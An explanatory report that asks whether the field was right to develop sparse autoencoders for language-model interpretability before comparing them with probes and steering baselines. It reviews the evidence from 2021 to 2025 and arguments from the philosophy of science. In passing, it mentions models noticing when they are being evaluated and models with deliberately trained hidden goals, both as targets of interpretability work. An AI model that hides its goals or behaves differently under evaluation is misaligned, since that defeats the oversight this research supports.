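# Was it reasonable to explore sparse autoencoders before testing them on practical tasks?

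## What sparse autoencoders are and which decisions are in question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it. A few people began trying SAEs on language models in 2022. The large AI laboratories built very large ones in 2024, and much of the field followed. Systematic comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks came mostly in 2025, with largely disappointing results. This report asks whether it was a mistake, given what people knew at the time, to invest in SAEs before making most of these comparisons.

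### Activations and superposition

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and most of what follows is easier to picture that way. Anyone who has the model can look at all of its activations, but it is hard to know what they mean.

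Interpreting single neurons, each of which is one entry in the list, sometimes works in image models but mostly doesn't in language models. Some neurons in image models respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and you learn very little from knowing that it is active.

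The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too. This does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is plausible for language, since few sentences involve both Korean and HTTP requests.

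*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time) it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. So superposition occurs in at least some networks, but the paper called it very unclear how far the result carries over to full-sized language models.

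Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time considering whether to train a language model without superposition, and concluded that this would not stop neurons from responding to several different contexts. In a simple example, a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token correctly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The neuron that fires in two contexts gives better predictions, so training favours it even without superposition. The remaining option was to take an ordinary model and untangle its activations afterwards.

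### How the method works

The idea is older than language models. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, traces it to work on images from around 2011 to 2014, in which SAE units came to respond to things like edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives a particularly clean version for language models.

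An SAE takes in one activation vector x. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant, which yields one score for each latent. A latent is one unit of the SAE, and there are usually many more latents than x has dimensions. Next comes a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative score with zero, so that a latent can be present to some degree or absent but never negative. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results, and the sum is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x. In symbols:

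$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ that the researcher chooses. The decoder directions have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking their values and lengthening the directions. Training uses no labels. Researchers hope that each latent will match one concept, which a person or another language model can then name by looking at the texts that activate it.

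*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. The same example can show how an SAE works. Let red be the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), so that they are at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose the SAE has one latent per colour and uses these directions both to encode and to decode, with the constants set to zero and λ set to 0.1.

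| Colours present | Activation | Scores (red, green, blue) | Latents | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Red at 2, green at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When only red is present, the interference appears as negative scores for green and blue. ReLU sets these to zero, so the SAE can recover three possible colours from two numbers. When two colours are present, the right ones still get positive scores, but at half their true strength, which is why the method needs concepts to be sparse.

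Even the first row doesn't have the lowest loss the SAE can reach. If the red latent is 1.95 instead of 2, the error rises to 0.0025, the penalty falls to 0.195, and the total drops from 0.2 to 0.1975. The penalty makes every latent a bit too low. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each activation.

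Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for the same mathematical problem but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

### Why the loss is a stand-in

The loss rewards accurate rebuilding with few latents and does not measure whether people can understand those latents. Researchers hope that training this way will also make the latents interpretable, but sometimes it doesn't. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose a model tracks two concepts, "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*".

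Suppose the first concept is the direction (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). The word "echo" then gives the activation (1, 0), and "elephant", which has both properties, gives (1, 1). An SAE whose latents match the two concepts rebuilds "elephant" with both latents at 1, so the penalty applies to a sum of 2. An SAE with a latent along the diagonal rebuilds it just as exactly with that one latent at 1.41, so it has the lower loss. But it gives a worse account of the model. Its other latent has to be active on "echo" and zero on "elephant", so the correct description of that latent is "starts with E, unless the word is *elephant*". Researchers call this feature absorption.

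Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but it would explain nothing.

Researchers can't check an SAE's latents against a list of the concepts a real model uses, because no such list exists. With artificial data, they can make the list themselves. In *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (2022), three researchers at the AI company Conjecture built activations by mixing directions they had chosen, then tested whether an SAE recovered those directions. It did when λ was in the right range. When λ was too low, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still get the directions wrong. A low reconstruction error on a real model therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the right concepts.

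Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. They relied instead on several signals, including manual inspection of the latents. A common substitute is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads some texts on which a latent is active, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. It is useful but can mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader explanation "stop" still scores well.

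### Tasks, baselines, probes and steering

The other way to check is to use the SAE on a downstream task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind define as one that a person can state without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful user requests is a downstream task by this definition, but finding interpretable latents is not.

A baseline is a simpler or established method applied to the same task. A study can have either baselines or a downstream task without having both. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, compared their SAEs with baselines such as random directions, but largely on the automated interpretability score, which is not a downstream task.

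The natural baseline for detecting harmful requests is a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The method is old and takes little compute, but it needs labels. It can also fail out of distribution, meaning on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as requests disguised with a trick that was absent from the training data.

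A sparse SAE probe does the same job but uses only a few SAE latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) build one by running the labelled activations through an SAE, finding the latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and fitting a classifier to the top 16 or 128 of them. One of their tasks is to tell basketball players from other athletes by name. In theory, if some latent represents "basketball", a probe on so few latents should need few examples and pick up few accidental patterns.

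Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations. Bricken and colleagues gave their small model the numbers from 1 to 10, held a latent for Arabic script at its highest observed value, and sampled the continuation to confirm that the latent makes Arabic script more likely. Steering doesn't require an SAE, since the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples also gives a direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated, in which simple steering did better than more complex methods.

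### Three decisions

People who argue about whether "the bet on SAEs" was reasonable tend to conflate three decisions, which different people made at different times and with very different amounts of resources.

The first decision was to try the method at all. From 2022 to late 2023, this involved few people and small models. After the Conjecture post, a few others repeated its toy experiment. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* lists Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai among them. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Bricken and colleagues used a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, although they trained SAEs of up to 131,072 latents on it.

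The second decision, made by a few laboratories in 2024, was to scale up SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this "a major priority" of Anthropic's interpretability team and report SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a set of SAEs his team released for other researchers took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as training GPT-3.

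The third decision, for much of the field to adopt SAEs as its default, was the sum of many choices by students, supervisors and small teams. Nanda calls the result "a bit of a craze" that lasted for most of 2024, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes SAEs as the field's hot topic for a year and a half. Kantamneni and colleagues write that the early papers led to better training methods, studies of SAEs' flaws, large public collections of SAEs, and benchmarks. Much more of this work was on SAEs themselves than on using them for something else.

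One can defend the first of these decisions and reject the third, because it is fair to judge a decision only by what people knew, or could easily have found out, when they made it. A project with a one in ten chance of returning fifty times its cost is a good bet, even though it will probably fail. So the results of 2025 cannot by themselves show that anyone chose badly in 2023, though they are a reason to look for warning signs that were already there or an easy test that nobody ran. Nanda, who helped to lead the effort to fully understand models and so is hardly a neutral judge, thinks it was right to see how far that ambition could go, and also that it hasn't worked out very well. Those two views are consistent.

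The standard also depends on when the decision was made. In December 2022, someone interested in SAEs could read *Toy Models of Superposition* and see some promising results on artificial data. A lab planning its work for 2024 could also read the two papers from autumn 2023. By late 2024, a student choosing a topic could see that SAEs with millions of latents had been trained on Claude and GPT-4, and could also have asked whether anyone had used them to do something a simpler method couldn't. There was little evidence on that question. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could still cite only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a real task, each a single example, and knew of only two in which SAEs had not helped.

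## What the evidence of 2023 supported

At the end of 2023, the case for SAEs rested mainly on the Conjecture post of December 2022 and the two papers of autumn 2023. These supported the conclusions that SAEs recover the right directions from suitable artificial data, and that many latents in small language models are much easier to interpret than neurons and affect the model's output as one would expect. It was still unclear whether SAEs would work as well on large models or beat simpler methods at anything practical. The early work did compare SAEs with baselines, but nearly always on interpretability rather than usefulness.

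### A precedent and a warning from 2021

Dictionary learning means finding a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that every data point is roughly a sum of a few of them. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. The method minimised nearly the same loss as an SAE, but instead of an encoder it used an iterative algorithm to search for the best combination of directions for each activation separately.

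They used a dictionary because a probe can only confirm that a model represents something the researcher already thought to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal things nobody expected. One direction they found responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as inches with centimetres in brackets. In layer 10, 191 of the 200 words that activated it most fitted this pattern, compared with none in layers 4 and 6.

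Yun and colleagues relied mostly on top-activating examples like these, but they also used labelled data to compare methods for telling whether the word "left" is a verb, as in "the employees left", or something else, as in "left wing". A classifier that used a single dictionary direction reached an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older tagger. (F1 combines the share of "verb" answers that are right with the share of verbs found.)

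This is weak evidence of usefulness because it covers only one word, and the researchers picked a direction they already knew responded to that word. A linear probe trained on the same layer to classify "left" would have been a more informative comparison, but they didn't report one. Still, they compared a dictionary direction with established methods two years before the SAE papers, and needed little more than a corpus with labelled words to do it.

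Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned about top-activating examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about what songs mean. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events, and among sentences from novels, they were about characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each dataset on its own suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

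They then showed people sets of ten sentences, without revealing whether a set was random or contained the top examples for some direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, against 14% of the sets of random sentences. Finding patterns in the neurons' top examples therefore wasn't good evidence that the neurons mean something. Random directions scored so high partly because similar sentences have similar activations, so the top examples for almost any direction come from a cluster of similar sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that keep their meaning across datasets, and they advised researchers to check every interpretation on more than one dataset.

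So a reader in 2023 had good reason to ask for a baseline of random directions, examples from the whole range of a latent's activity, and results on a second dataset. Together, the two SAE papers supplied the baseline and the examples, but neither repeated its interpretability scoring on a second dataset.

### Do SAEs find the right directions?

The Conjecture experiment on artificial data is the only one of the three in which anyone knew the right answer. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge chose twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions. To make the data more like real activations, they made some directions more common than others and let some tend to occur together. They measured success by taking each true direction g in the set G, finding the most similar direction d in the SAE's dictionary D, and averaging the similarities:

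$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{d \in D}\ \cos(g, d)$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If an SAE finds one of two true directions exactly and misses the other by 60 degrees, it scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Extra and duplicate latents don't affect the score, which the three researchers listed as a weakness.

SAEs recovered the true directions almost completely. The sparsity penalty λ could vary nearly tenfold without harming recovery, and the SAE could have up to eight times as many latents as there were true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might well reconstruct the data without finding the true directions. The only other method they tried, an autoencoder trained on noisy inputs, did very slightly worse. Principal component analysis would have been a poor comparison, since it can't find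 more directions than the data has dimensions.

The researchers looked for indirect signs that an SAE had the right settings, which they could use on language models. One sign was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, because they reasoned that there are many possible wrong dictionaries but only one right one. On the artificial data, agreement peaked at the correct settings. On a small six-layer language model, however, SAEs of different sizes often learned different directions. Even the largest SAEs had no dead latents (latents that never activate), whereas on the artificial data dead latents had appeared once an SAE was too big.

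The post gives seven possible reasons for the mismatch. Some are mundane, such as SAEs that were too small or hadn't trained for long enough, and Sharkey later strongly suspected the latter. A more troubling one is that a language model may not have consistent "true" directions to find. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported further work from January and February 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. By June, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported that the method worked on simulated data, had struggled on real models, and now showed promise on extremely small ones.

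Bricken and colleagues had better evidence of agreement. They trained two copies of their one-layer transformer that differed only in their random starting weights, trained an SAE on each, and matched each latent in the first SAE to the closest one in the second. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The latents are therefore not accidents of a single training run. But both models learned from the same text, which could explain some of the agreement.

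Two other findings make it doubtful that there is one right dictionary. The first is what Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text. With 4,096 latents it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and one to digits. The third made no sense until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into readable text. The SAE had found something that researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for, but feature splitting also means that the latents you get depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of latents and that smaller dictionaries summarise it.

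Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and plotted accuracy against sparsity. If there were one correct decomposition, one might expect a visible bend in the curve where the SAE reaches it, but the curve was smooth. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

### Are the latents easier to interpret?

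This is where the evidence was strongest. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and computed automated interpretability scores for 150 latents per layer. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and GPT-3.5 made the predictions on ten fragments of text per latent, of which five were strongly activating and five random. The researchers did the same for four kinds of baseline:

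- the model's own dimensions, which are the counterpart of single neurons in the part of the model they studied
- random directions
- principal components, the directions along which activations vary most
- independent components, directions chosen to be as statistically independent of one another as possible

In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far higher than all of these. By the fifth of the model's six layers they were about level with independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that latents there are harder to explain from the input alone because their main role is to affect the output. Independent component analysis was also at a disadvantage because it converges slowly, so the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations, while the SAEs had 5 to 50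 million.

The scores were not high in absolute terms. The first five latents in one layer, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The explanation for the latent with the negative score was "actions performed by a subject or object", which is so broad that it would fit much of English text.

They also checked some obvious ways the comparison could be unfair. Scoring only on random fragments lowered all the scores but left the SAEs ahead, especially in early layers. Limiting principal and independent components to be active as often as SAE latents closed only a small part of the gap. The advantage also appeared in SAEs with *fewer* latents than the model has dimensions, so a good score is not evidence that an SAE has extracted more concepts than there are dimensions. Extracting those additional concepts was the reason for using SAEs.

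Bricken and colleagues used a weaker baseline but a more careful measure. They had noticed in earlier work that many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the examples that activate them most strongly, but turn out to have several when you look at weaker examples. So they drew examples evenly from the whole range of activity. One of them, who didn't know which items were latents and which were neurons, scored 412 intervals of activity on a scale that goes up to 14. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents.

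The language model Claude gave similar results, predicting the activity of latents better than that of neurons. It also used explanations to predict which tokens a latent makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. These evaluations left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, about 11%, because they were never or almost never active.

The median neuron scored 0, so the field badly needed something better than neurons, but this also made neurons an easy baseline to beat. Bricken and colleagues didn't try principal components, independent components or random directions as baselines. They did run a control that Cunningham and colleagues lacked, an SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the original model, although the human annotator preferred the original model's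 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar SAE quality metrics for random and trained models.

Nanda, who was not part of the Anthropic team, soon replicated the main result by training an SAE on a different one-layer model. A significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. But more than half of all the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents detected the same direction, and Nanda couldn't work out what it represented.

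### Do the latents matter to the model?

An SAE learns only from activations, so it could pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested this on a few latents, which they chose for being easy to check. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the latent off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE is not trained on the model's output, so the match between what activates the latent and how the latent affects that output is independent evidence that the model uses it.

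To see how much of the layer the SAE captures as a whole, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They compared this with the damage from setting the layer to zero:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here L is the model's prediction loss in each case. The main SAE recovered 79% and the largest one 94.5%. However, setting a layer to zero is so destructive that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well by comparison. According to an appendix to the paper, the percentage is an overestimate, and a transformer trained from scratch with a small layer in place of the original can reach similar figures.

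Cunningham and colleagues reported the damage more directly. When they replaced the activations in just one layer of the smaller Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is a large loss. A perplexity of 40 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" also tested whether latents help to locate the cause of a behaviour. A language model should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The experiment ran the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on an altered sentence and put back latent values from the original until the original behaviour returned. Restoring the behaviour this way required fewer latents than principal components. Sparser SAEs needed even fewer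 latents, but restored the behaviour less exactly because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

A version of the paper from autumn 2023 includes an experiment closer to practical use. The aim was to stop the same model from predicting a person's gender from their name while changing as little else as possible. Cunningham and colleagues compared removing a single latent with two established methods: LEACE, which removes a concept so that no linear probe can recover it, and removing the difference between the average activations for male and female names. Removing some single latents in early layers worked better than either method and disrupted the rest of the model's behaviour less. Removing those latents often also worked when the model had to predict "he" or "she" in a sentence about shopping, where both established methods failed.

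This experiment compared an SAE with serious baselines on a downstream task, so at least one such test was done in 2023. But it covered one concept in one small model, and the SAE clearly won only in early layers. The researchers also needed labelled names to find the right latents, so using the SAE did not remove the need for labels. I think it was a promising result that warranted many more experiments like it.

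### What remained open

| Comparison | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons or the model's own dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random directions | No | Yes | No |
| Principal and independent components | No | Yes | No |
| A model with random weights | No | No | Yes |
| Linear probes for detecting a concept | No | No | No |
| Simpler directions for steering | No | Only for erasing gender | No |

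The last two rows matter most for usefulness. Bricken and colleagues said a good decomposition would, among other things, let people monitor a model for a particular latent and change the model's behaviour in predictable ways. They showed that steering with a latent works, but not that it works better than steering with a direction found without an SAE. Nobody had checked whether a latent detects a concept as well as a probe trained to detect it.

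It was also uncertain how far the results would carry over to larger models. In a one-layer transformer, latents affect the output almost directly, which makes them easy to study. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this might make their results less likely to generalise, but were reassured by Cunningham and colleagues' work on models with more layers. In that work, however, the advantage of sparse autoencoders over other methods faded towards the last layers.

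Another worry was how much compute SAEs might need for large models. Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour on a single graphics processor. But Bricken and colleagues calculated that, for a layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would have 20 billion weights, with 10,000 × 1,000,000 in the encoder and the same number in the decoder. Training it could take more compute than training the original model. The Conjecture post had raised the same possibility a year earlier, as well as the possibility that the research might be of no use for interpreting the most advanced models.

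Researchers were making progress on some of the technical problems. Cunningham and colleagues had trouble with the layers that contain a model's neurons, where so many latents died that sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score. Bricken and colleagues worked on the same kind of layer and reduced the problem by periodically resetting dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Progress like this helps explain their confidence in the post announcing their paper, where they wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

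The paper gives less support for that. The researchers say that without a satisfactory measure of success, they are to some extent "wandering in the dark." A larger SAE doesn't solve this scientific problem.

Sharkey, who also supervised the work of Cunningham and colleagues, reviewed the Conjecture post after both papers had come out. Sharkey predicted that SAEs would be a central method in the field for the foreseeable future, and estimated that the post had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Sharkey also listed problems that SAEs left unsolved. The latents were probably too fine-grained and probably not the ones that matter most to how the model works, and SAEs did not automatically explain how latents interact.

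## The case for exploring first, and how much of a field it justifies

At the end of 2023, SAEs looked promising, but nobody knew whether they were useful. People who defend developing them anyway can acknowledge this and still argue that a new method deserves some work before anyone requires practical results from it. This is a good argument for a few people running cheap experiments, but it gets weaker as the costs rise, and it gives no reason for most of a field to join in.

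### The argument

The argument for exploring first is slightly older than the two SAE papers of autumn 2023. That August, the essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* reviewed the ways interpretability might make AI safer and found nearly all of them unconvincing. Richard Ngo, who had debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021 about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, objected in the comments that this is the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that big breakthroughs have uses that are very hard to imagine beforehand, just as nobody could have described the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was.

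For SAEs, one can combine this with points that other people have made and get an argument with four premises:

1. Interpretability had no agreed methods or measures, so there was no standard test for a new method to pass.
2. The first experiments were cheap.
3. If SAEs worked, they would help with almost every other interpretability task.
4. A young method can fail a test that a mature version of it would pass.

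**Conclusion:** it was reasonable to develop SAEs for a while before requiring them to beat simpler methods at something practical.

### Do the premises hold?

There was no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working, but practical tasks often come with their own measures, as the early tests on the word "left" and on erasing gender had shown. Counting how many basketball players a classifier labels correctly, for example, doesn't require a theory of interpretability.

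More ambitious tasks were harder to come by. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Nanda's team explained its change of direction, points out that models have become much more interesting to study. Before 2025, they showed hardly any sign of noticing when they were being evaluated, so nobody could test whether an SAE helps to suppress that awareness. Researchers also now have better techniques for training a hidden goal into a model, which they can then ask colleagues to find. Such tasks are a fairer test of a method for discovering the unexpected than classifying athletes is, but researchers would have had trouble testing SAEs on them in 2023.

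The early experiments took little compute. By 2024 the leading work took much more, along with a lot of researchers' time. The Google DeepMind team spent much of that year on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable representation of any activation. They now feel that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether SAEs could provide one. They found that nothing broke when they moved to much larger models, and that some designs had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. But they couldn't say what a lower error meant, or what error would be low enough.

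The potential benefit was large. Being able to turn any activation into a short list of accurately named concepts would make it easier to monitor a model, steer it, and find out why it did something strange. A Google DeepMind researcher who commented on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* similarly described the team's interpretability work as mainly a bet on creating new abilities that safety techniques could build on.

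The value of *partial* success is much less clear. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a figure like "90% of the performance was preserved" is close to meaningless. Preventing deception might require 99%, or it might only require that the SAE represent deception well, which has little to do with the overall figure. An SAE that captures most of a model's concepts but misses harmfulness would not help someone detect harmful requests.

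Understanding a network has sometimes led to a better one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases, starting with Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a new way of attributing an image model's output to parts of its input and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. This supports the hope that interpretability will be useful in other areas, but it is weaker support for exploring first, because Zeiler and Fergus put their method to practical use themselves.

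The premise about young methods matters most, and Kevin Zollman discusses an example from medicine in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the bacteria were there. The 1954 study had used a stain that doesn't reveal them, so a test that looked reasonable had led most researchers away from a correct idea for almost thirty years.

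The same could have happened to SAEs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that techniques that eventually turn out very well often start out much worse than alternatives that have already had a lot of work. Linear probes are old and well understood, whereas in 2023 people were still working out how to stop most of an SAE's latents from dying. Some flaws did turn out to be fixable. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training loss that greatly reduces feature absorption. They also say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, so a bad result in 2023 would have been hard to interpret.

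However, this only justifies continuing after a bad result, not skipping the test. A team could have compared SAEs with probes in 2023, recorded the score, and carried on. Smith and colleagues note about their own experiment that even a test an SAE fails gives researchers a way to measure whether later SAEs are getting better. In the ulcer case, too, researchers needed a second test with a better stain.

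There is also a limit to how long people can defend a method by saying it is new. Nanda describes people who say that SAEs will match probes in a year and be far better a year later, and calls this position unfalsifiable, though possibly true. Nanda's rule of thumb is that a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now. That seems about right for a method with hundreds of people working on it, but it would have been too strict in early 2023, when a handful of people were working on models a thousand times smaller than the ones that mattered.

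### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguishes *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it to see what problems it can solve. He argues that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it is still far behind them. Galileo's physics is one of his examples. At first it explained much less than Aristotle's, but it soon explained some things that Aristotle's followers had struggled to explain, which made it reasonable to pursue well before there was enough reason to accept it.

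Pursuing SAEs was easy to justify at the end of 2023. In ten months the method had gone from artificial data to finding interpretable latents in real language models, and those latents were more interpretable than neurons. The evidence did not support accepting SAEs, either by treating latents as the concepts a model really uses or by preferring SAEs to probes for a practical job.

By Laudan's standard, though, the justification for pursuing an approach can run out, because it depends on how quickly the approach solves problems. A lower reconstruction error counts only if it solves a problem somebody has. SAEs grew enormously in 2024 and their metrics improved, but examples of SAEs helping with a real task remained rare. So the case for pursuing SAEs was probably getting weaker in the same year that most people took them up. Finding interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet can fairly be counted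 as solving a problem, since it had been an open question whether the method would work on large models at all, but later work could not solve that problem again.

Around 1900, the philosopher Charles Peirce argued that a hypothesis that takes little effort to test deserves an early trial even if it is unlikely to be true, because you lose little by trying it and can soon move on. People sometimes defend the early work on SAEs this way, and the argument does support training a few. But Peirce was concerned with the effort needed to test a hypothesis. Comparing a small SAE with a linear probe also took little effort, so the same reasoning supports making that comparison early.

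### Do researchers need to know what a discovery is for?

Two years later, Ngo made the point about unforeseeable uses again, in response to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In it, the Google DeepMind team recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on a concrete task that stands in for it. Ngo commented that this sort of reasoning steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Ngo wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of mechanics and evolution, especially before they had worked out the theories.

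This is convincing about uses, but researchers can test an idea before they know its uses. Darwin didn't know what evolution would do for medicine, but he could still check whether it explained which species live on which islands. Similarly, without knowing what SAEs would be used for, researchers could have checked whether a latent detects Arabic text as well as a probe does. Ngo might agree. In the 2023 comment, Ngo complained that safety researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcomes they want and too little looking for lines of investigation that "actually allow useful feedback".

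We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Plenty of failed ideas had no foreseeable use either, so you can't use the lack of one to choose which ideas to work on. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* made a similar reply to Ngo in 2023, saying that the argument proves too much and that you can only find out whether a direction is promising by looking at its particular strengths and difficulties.

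*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by the interpretability researcher David Bau, answers the Google DeepMind post with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, Venetian craftsmen made spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built one, and soon improved its magnification from three times to twenty. Venetian senators could use it to see ships fifty miles away, hours before the ships were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled Galileo's salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and found the moons of Jupiter.

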